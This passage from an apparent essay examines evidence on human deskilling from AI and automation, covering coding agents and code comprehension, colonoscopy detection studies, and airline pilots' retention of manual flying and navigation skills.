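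People who used the agent produced more accurate pages and finished sooner, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did about as well as the others, although they had started from better code. Among people whose first version was equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better. The agent's users lost much of their head start because they understood their code less well.

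Approving the agent's edits one file at a time did not make up for this. The seven students who did so answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending the next request. But those seven had also known more about web programming at the start, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. This is a small result, but it bears directly on the argument from supervision because it suggests that people learn less about code by reviewing it than by writing it.

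There are two reasons for caution. First, both groups had some AI, so the experiment cannot show how either compares with people working alone. Second, the agent's users did worse on the three kinds of question about what was in their code and what it was for, but not clearly worse on the fourth, which asked how the page would behave if a piece of the code changed. Predicting the effect of a change is arguably closest to what a reviewer does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the program behaves.

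Experienced engineers may not read AI-written code closely either. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) describes four software engineers who used the coding agent Cline to write a script. None could say afterwards how many functions it contained. One engineer, when asked why they had made no further changes, answered, "I trust Cline". A sample of four is weak evidence, and an engineer can open the file and count the functions, but the answer is a fair example of automation bias.

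### What a reviewer needs to know

AI already writes most of the code at some companies. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) takes that figure from a securities filing. According to the filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Alphabet's finance chief told investors early in 2026 that agents wrote about half of the company's code, according to The Stack.

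Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so engineers have to choose which changes to read closely and leave the rest to automatic tests or other AI systems. Programming suits this better than most work because a computer can run the code and compare the result with the expected one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) counts code among the tasks that automatic checks can verify, provided that suitable test cases exist. This is a good objection to the argument from supervision, since a company with thorough tests may not need a person to read each line. But a test covers only what somebody thought to test. For example, a check that a customer can pay will not reveal that a double click charges the customer twice.

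So the reviewer needs to foresee how a system could fail, recognise a poor design, and find the cause of a failure that the tests missed. Remembering exact syntax matters much less, as Shen and Tamkin accept. A reviewer also needs to know the particular system, as an outage at Amazon illustrates.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had begun requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, after a run of outages on its shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

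Amazon calls the report of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this account with the leaked documents. According to the Financial Times, someone removed a reference to generative AI from the briefing before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully in place.

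Amazon seems to have added human checks, whether or not the sign-off rule existed. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents that set out temporary extra steps for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. The Stack reported that Amazon said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an earlier incident in its cloud business.

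The reported rule would require a human to review each change. That review could easily become nominal if a few senior engineers had to approve everything that many more juniors produced with AI. According to a column in The Straits Times, an eight-month study at an American technology company found that a surge in output from generative AI came with fatigue and weaker decisions. The wiki incident also shows the limits of inspecting AI-written code. If Amazon's account is right, there was no such code to inspect, and someone who knew how the system really worked would have been most likely to catch the mistake.

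### Where the next senior engineers come from

Today's senior engineers mostly learned by writing and fixing code before AI could do it for them. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that the small, repetitive tasks on which juniors build expertise are also the ones companies are most likely to give to AI. In 1983, Bainbridge reported the same worry about plant operators. If the worry proves right, a sign-off rule would work until the current senior engineers leave, and the company would then have trouble replacing them.

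Managers might not notice in time that a junior engineer is learning almost nothing, because that engineer could look just as productive as one who is learning a great deal. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew little about web programming submitted work as accurate as that of the stronger students when both had the agent. The difference appeared only when the researchers asked them about their code.

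The evidence for a coming shortage is indirect, since these experiments lasted an hour or two and did not track participants into senior jobs. AI may also review code so well within ten years that few companies need people with this skill. I would not want a bank to rely on that, but a person building a website for fun can. A company that trains juniors the slow way pays the whole cost, while its competitors may later hire the engineers it trained, so companies will probably do less of this training than the industry needs.

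### Remedies, tested and untested

The easiest remedy is to change the tool. Anthropic points to settings meant to build understanding, such as the Learning and Explanatory modes in its own Claude Code and the Study Mode in ChatGPT. Shen and Tamkin also mention these settings but did not test them. Researchers have tested a similar idea in Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code an AI has just generated. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports that programmers using Ivie answered 90% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65% for those using an ordinary chatbot in their editor. This is the best result for any of the remedies, but both groups used AI, so Ivie's users may still have understood less than people who write their own code.

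*Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding agents should be designed so that developers keep learning. Developers used to learn a good deal incidentally while searching for a fix, reading explanations and comparing solutions, and an agent that goes straight to the fix removes those opportunities. Balepur and colleagues suggest that when a user makes a lazy request, such as one pasted straight from the task description, the agent could ask them to look at the code and rephrase the request in technical terms. They have not tested this, and it might annoy users enough to make them switch tools, since the students in their experiment preferred the agent even though they recognised that they understood less.

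Employers could instead change how they assign tasks. Tomašev and colleagues propose software that tracks each junior's progress and assigns tasks just beyond what that person can already do. The AI would supply templates at first and withdraw them as the junior improved. The proposal has not been tested in a trial. Juniors may get these tasks wrong, so a senior engineer would have to spend time checking them, and the company would have to exclude its most critical work.

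Assigning a task to a person does not guarantee that they will do it without AI. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the next pilot reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings, and few employers would want to check recordings of their staff every day.

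Another approach is to let people use AI as they like and then check what they understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as for either of the two previous editions, despite the new requirements. It is not yet known whether the videos show which authors understand their papers. An author could read out a script that an AI wrote, and viewers cannot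 ask the author questions during a recorded video.

Understanding is harder to fake in a conversation. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Kannam and colleagues on programming courses, in which interviewing students about their code helped them learn. A company with a sign-off rule could do something similar with little extra effort by having the junior engineer explain each important change and answer questions about it before the senior engineer approves it.

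## Endoscopists working without AI after using it

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test of deskilling than the trials with pupils and programmers, because clinics routinely count what their experienced doctors find and some clinics have switched an AI on and off.

### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist is mainly looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them.

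An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopist has a high rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination, or to die of it. A missed adenoma usually causes no symptoms, so nobody may learn of the mistake until the adenoma has become a cancer. Older people and men have more adenomas, so a clinic's rate can fall either because its doctors search less well or because its mix of patients has changed.

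The AI in these studies, known as computer-aided detection, draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist still steers the camera and decides what to remove. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Studies of routine practice have often found no such benefit.

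### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The clinics were taking part in a trial called ACCEPT, in which the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the days without AI with ones from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

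Before they started using AI, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the whole drop was due to loss of skill, then for about one patient in 17, the doctors found no adenoma but would have found one a few months earlier. The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four endoscopists improved. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had thought there might be a small effect but had not expected one this large.

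On days with AI, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%. That was higher than their rate without AI in the same months, but lower than their rate before the clinics had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. A simpler possibility is that the patients examined after AI was introduced had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

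The study also gives little sign that the endoscopists missed more of the most dangerous growths, called advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer. They found 0.062 per examination before the AI and 0.063 afterwards. These numbers are small, though, and the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

### Objections to the Polish result

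The main weakness is that the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. ACCEPT randomly assigned patients to days with or without AI, but only once the clinics had the software. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were part of that random assignment. The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% of them were men, up from 38%. The larger share of men should have raised the detection rate, while the lower age should have reduced it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the clinics introduced AI. However, they adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, and the clinics had no recorded reason for 37% of the examinations.

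The clinics also became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and a doctor who spends less time looking will probably find fewer adenomas, with or without AI. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, which Zhou considers an important omission.

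The fall also varied by clinic. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points, while the two that started at 22–23% dropped much less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates of the clinics that started low, and those rates fell too.

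Some critics accepted the study's numbers but interpreted them differently. In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists who can rely on the AI to spot polyps focus on other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining to the camera. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. If the Polish result is real, the clinics were not meeting that condition.

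In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest that the problem could be worse than the study indicates. Budzyń and colleagues did not count sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer and are harder to spot. Levartovsky and Kopylov also mention an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI, as if waiting for a box to appear. A doctor who kept that habit when working without AI would miss polyps.

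Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and the other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that serrated lesions might show a larger effect. They called their own study hypothesis-generating and said that trials must now determine whether the effect is real. Outside reviewers have differed over how strong the study's evidence is. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes it as a signal that needs confirming, which seems more accurate because the study made only one uncontrolled comparison.

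### Thirteen endoscopists in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 more after the researchers removed it. The analysis covered 5,013 examinations. Yuichi Mori, of the University of Oslo, worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so the two do not come from rival research groups.

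The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp. The endoscopist estimates the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument.

| Group and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI in use on other days |
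| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The AI clearly helped the inexperienced endoscopists, whose detection rate rose from 31.9% (216 of 678) to 39.5% (257 of 651). Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last, but once they allowed for who did the examinations, the odds of finding a polyp without AI in the last phase were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted rate in that phase was higher, at 36.3% (173 of 476), but the three endoscopists who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of those examinations, which raised the group's average.

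The experienced group's rate hardly changed in any phase. Three of the six endoscopists ended with a lower rate than they started with, and three with a higher one. The trial therefore found neither a loss nor a gain of unaided skill in either group.

For the inexperienced endoscopists, the odds ratio of 1.03 is weak evidence that AI did no harm. Their last-phase examinations took place, on average, about 17 months after their first-phase ones. They should have improved with practice in that time, which could have hidden any loss of skill from using AI. The share of their patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists found far fewer polyps, also fell from 26% to 15%, and the median age rose from 56 to 61. Both changes made polyps easier to find in the last phase, and the odds ratio is not adjusted for either. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown how much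 they improved through practice alone.

### How both results could be right

Pedersen and colleagues explain the disagreement mainly by timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. An endoscopist who had the AI's boxes yesterday may half expect them today, but may stop expecting them after a few weeks without them. If so, the Polish study measured a temporary lapse of attention, and the doctors kept their underlying skill. A clinic whose AI breaks down for an afternoon would still have a problem, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

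It is plausible that lost skill returns, but the Norwegian trial does not show it. Nobody measured how well the endoscopists worked unaided during the months when they were using AI, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The experienced endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use the software effectively, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. If they took little notice of the AI, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

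The two studies also counted different lesions. The Polish rate covers adenomas of any size but excludes sessile serrated lesions, while the Norwegian rate includes serrated lesions but excludes anything under 5 mm. If endoscopists who use AI become careless about tiny adenomas but still notice bigger ones, detection would fall in Poland and hold steady in Norway. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. The loss would then be less serious for patients, because tiny adenomas are the least likely to become cancer.

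The patients also differed. Budzyń and colleagues excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease, who made up 13% of the Norwegian patients. Pedersen and colleagues excluded people referred by the national screening programme after a positive stool test. It is therefore a coincidence that experienced doctors in both countries started at rates of about 28%, and the Norwegian figures can't be read as a continuation of the Polish ones.

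The Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula for comparing two percentages gives nearly 1,400. The experienced group did about 1,050 in each phase, and the inexperienced group did only 476 in the last phase.

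### Three years of alternating in Yokohama

A Japanese study makes the timing explanation harder to accept. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists at a Yokohama hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The doctors worked both with and without AI throughout the three years, much as the Polish doctors used AI on some days and not others. Yet endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in the rooms without AI, and the rest stayed about the same.

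The researchers analyzed 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI, and matched the two groups to make them alike. The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), presented the result as reassuring but noted that the study took place at a single hospital, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI on its research team. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

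The matching may not have worked well either. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the equally large group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team attributes this mainly to differences between the patients that the matching missed. That is probably right, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and an endoscopist would hardly need AI to see one. But if the groups differed that much in cancers, they may also have differed in adenomas, which could have hidden a decline in skill.

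The Polish study covered only about the first three months with AI. Perhaps doctors search less carefully when the AI's boxes are new and then learn to work both with and without them, which would reconcile the Polish and Japanese results. No study has followed the same endoscopists closely enough to find out.

### What American veterans' hospitals gained

Any loss of unaided skill has to be weighed against what the AI finds. The best evidence on this comes from *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026). The US Veterans Health Administration randomly chose which of its hospitals and clinics received AI first. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with AI, while it fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 sites without it. The comparison covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies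 by 816 endoscopists.

This counts against the suggestion by Budzyń and colleagues that AI's benefit might come largely from doctors doing worse in the unaided group. The comparison sites had not received the AI, so using it there could not have made their doctors worse. The sites with AI also improved on their own earlier results, and even endoscopists who started with rates above 65% found more.

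The study cannot show whether those endoscopists became worse at working without the AI, because the researchers had no record of which examinations used it. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey used the AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. The higher overall detection rate therefore mostly reflects assisted work, but it does suggest that any loss in unassisted examinations was smaller than the gain from the AI. A quarter of those surveyed worried about relying on the AI too much.

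Jason Dominitz compares the software to blind-spot indicators in cars, which may make drivers worse without them but still prevent accidents. By that reasoning, a clinic that always has working AI could reasonably accept some deskilling. But the software can only mark polyps that the camera shows, so it could not make up for endoscopists becoming careless about exposing the folds of the bowel. Finding more adenomas also does not necessarily reduce deaths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. ACCEPT may eventually show whether it does, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026).

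### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works with and without AI in random order. To separate deskilling from changes in patients, such a trial would need one group of endoscopists to start using AI while a similar group did not. Both groups would work unaided on randomly chosen days, so researchers could compare their unaided detection over the same months. The researchers would then withdraw the AI from the first group and keep measuring, weekly at first. If unaided detection fell while the AI was in use and recovered after it was withdrawn, Pedersen and colleagues would be right about timing, but if it did not recover, the loss of skill would be more lasting.

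The trial should count laboratory-confirmed adenomas by size, include serrated lesions, and record inspection times. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 unaided examinations in each group, and detecting a fall half that size would take about 3,400. The trial would need more than these numbers because examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

The veterans' hospitals would have been a good place to study this, since they had hundreds of endoscopists and a random rollout. But the administration has since used the results to justify buying AI for all of its sites, so it no longer has a group of doctors without access. Other health systems could still do such a study if they planned the measurements before buying the equipment. Switching AI off on random days might mean that some patients' adenomas are missed. The Polish trial did this on the grounds that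 colonoscopy with and without AI are both routine care, which will be harder to argue if AI turns out to prevent cancers.

### What the European curriculum asks for

Clinics have to decide what to do before such a trial has results. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy gives its advice in a position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. The society recommends that endoscopists be competent in standard procedures before they use AI, understand roughly how it works, and get practical training on approved systems. They should also know about automation bias and the opposite tendency to dismiss an AI after seeing it make a mistake, and learn not to rely on AI alone. Clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

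At least 90% of the voting experts supported each of these points, but the points were based on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies to grade. Mori and colleagues say a clinic may consider withdrawing the AI if monitoring reveals harm. They add that a period without it might be needed to see how it has affected the doctors.

The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should have AI from the start or only after learning the basics. There is little evidence on this question of never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found, in a study of only six people, that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues,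 2026) argues against withholding AI from trainees and proposes using simulators in which the AI and the trainee disagree, so that trainees learn when to trust it. That could help with the separate problem of doctors following wrong advice, but it would not show how well a trainee searches without AI.

A clinic that always leaves the AI on measures only its doctors' detection rate with AI, which can rise while their unaided skill declines. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals track assisted and unaided rates separately and schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off. Even then, a clinic would struggle to judge individual doctors. With 100 unaided examinations, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could score from 19% to 37%, so a six-point fall could not be distinguished from chance. Clinics would have to pool results across their endoscopists, or wait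 for years, to learn whether using the AI had reduced the doctors' skill.

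## Airline pilots and manual flying

Airlines have worried for decades about keeping pilots skilled at flying tasks that automation now handles. The US aviation regulator published a report on pilots and cockpit automation in 1996. Airlines have an advantage over hospitals because pilots can practice flying without automation in a simulator, where a crash hurts no one.

An autopilot holds the height, speed or heading that the pilots set, and a flight management computer follows a route they have entered. Unlike modern AI, these systems are not trained on data and cannot produce a fluent wrong answer to an open question, so findings about how often autopilots fail are of little use for judging AI. But people who work with either kind of system practise less, watch more and may have to take over at a bad moment, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators.

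### Air France flight 447

On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from recorders that had lain on the Atlantic seabed for almost two years.

About three and a half hours after take-off, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other was 37 and had more than twice as many. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet.

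By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

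The copilot took over and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed and told him several times to descend. The copilot eased the nose down a little, but the aircraft kept climbing. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

By then a stall warning was sounding, and it continued for 54 seconds. The copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. At about the same time, the speed readings became invalid again and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings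 returned and set off the warning again. None of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

### Had the pilots forgotten how to fly?

*Flying* magazine's "The Final Chapter" links almost all of the events in this accident to the crew's training and expectations. This is a milder version of the story people often tell, in which the pilots relied on automation for so long that they forgot how to fly.

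The BEA found serious gaps in training. The copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet and when they expected the warning. An aircraft at cruising height is much closer to a stall, and airline pilots get no practice at flying there by hand. The copilots therefore had little chance to learn the skill they needed, so their case is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The investigators also had no earlier measurement of how well these pilots flew by hand, so they could not have shown that automation had made their flying worse.

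The cockpit displays probably misled the crew. The flight director is a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared and then came back, at times indicating that the nose should go up, and the BEA thinks the copilot may have followed them. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast, or that this type of aircraft could not stall. Crews in earlier incidents with faulty speed readings had often doubted the stall warning too. Several of the BEA's 41 recommendations therefore deal with cockpit design, certification and the oversight of airlines.

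More training is not an obvious remedy. All three pilots had practised a loss of reliable airspeed in the simulator during the 2008–09 training season, the copilot at the controls only four months before the crash. Yet the crew did not connect what they saw with the procedure they had practised. The BEA's explanation is that crews knew the simulator scenario in advance, so it never startled them, and that the simulator could not reproduce all the ways the fault might appear.

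### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Experiments are better evidence than accidents of which skills fade. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether the same happens to pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

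Researchers recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, and put them in a NASA simulator. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. They switched off different parts of the automation and recorded an error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned height. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

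The pilots had retained their hand-flying skills fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, they missed 7 of 48 speed targets when flying that way and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did worse during the missed approach, which was busier. According to the paper's table, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it, although the text reverses the two conditions.

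The pilots' navigation skills had declined more. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate using radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But seven misplaced the point for breaking off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three went below the minimum safe height. Four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

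The researchers also disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures and then introduced three faults.

| Fault (16 pilots) | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned height | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

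Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many kept following the faulty instrument. The airspeed test resembled Air France flight 447, except that the false readings in the test agreed with one another. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, which the Air France copilot did not do. Only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before they solved the problem, while the others had between 4 and 13.

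The study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group, so it can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses. Pilots who had never used a flight management computer might also have made mistakes at an unfamiliar airport with no help from a colleague. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, since every pilot had once learned the task thoroughly. The same contrast between handling and thinking had appeared in 1971.

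To find out why some pilots did better than others, Casner and colleagues asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. When the computer was navigating, 20% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when the pilots navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Perhaps pilots who closely follow what the automation is doing keep their skills, which would make good supervision a form of practice. But some people may concentrate better at everything, and a sample of 16 is too small to separate these explanations. The researchers also doubt that people can keep their minds on a system that rarely fails.

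If thinking skills fade faster than handling skills, AI tools are more worrying than autopilots, because the tools that programmers and doctors use mostly take over recognising, diagnosing and planning. An endoscopist who uses AI still steers the camera by hand in every examination, but no longer has to search the screen unaided.

### What the American regulator asks for

In the United States, airlines must train their pilots in manual flying and in monitoring the aircraft's path. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, explains how to do so. It says that every pilot in the cockpit, including the one not flying, should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. To keep pilots proficient, airlines should identify suitable occasions for manual flying on ordinary flights. They should also divide the work so that the pilot flying can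 concentrate on the aircraft's path while a colleague handles other tasks, such as messages to the company.

The FAA lists the circular as active, but it is not binding, and an airline may meet the training rules in other ways. It also took years to produce. A joint working group of regulators, industry and researchers updated the 1996 report in 2013, and an advisory committee began issuing recommendations in 2015. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that when the draft appeared, the FAA was still citing "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation.

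There is little evidence that such measures work. The FAA based its advice on studies of accidents and incidents, which can show that poor control of the flight path contributed to a crash, but not that an extra hour of hand-flying each month would have prevented it.

Seven of the 16 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training, the refresher sessions that airline pilots attend throughout their careers. They handled the three faults no better than the other nine. This is the closest thing to a test of whether such practice helps, but it relies on pilots' memories of their training and includes too few pilots to detect a moderate benefit. Still, the result fits the experience of the Air France crew. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures without teaching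 pilots how to approach an unfamiliar one.

An airline could also follow the advice on manual flying but have its pilots practise in a way that misses important skills. When a pilot switches off the autopilot but leaves the flight director on, a computer still works out where to point the nose. Eleven of the 16 pilots practised this way, and Casner and colleagues think it probably does too little to keep pilots' reading of the instruments sharp. It also gives no practice in navigation if the computer is still following the route. They recommend more practice with the flight director off, and separate practice in navigating and diagnosing faults, for which a desktop computer may be good enough. Desktop practice would be cheap, and an airline could vary the faults so that pilots could not predict them.

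### Leaving one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed relying even more on automation during long flights. European rules require two pilots on all jet airliners. The manufacturers would let one sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone, for up to two and a half hours at a time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

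Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be. Their work included interviews, a survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. EASA says one set took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024.

The pilot flying might fall ill or lose consciousness. In an older simulator study, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a human colleague, who can see sweating or strange behaviour and ask what is wrong. Software could watch for illogical commands, but a pilot may give no commands for long stretches of cruise flight. A pilot might also fall asleep. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought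 they had briefly nodded off.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose to divert to an unsuitable airport and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could check them all.

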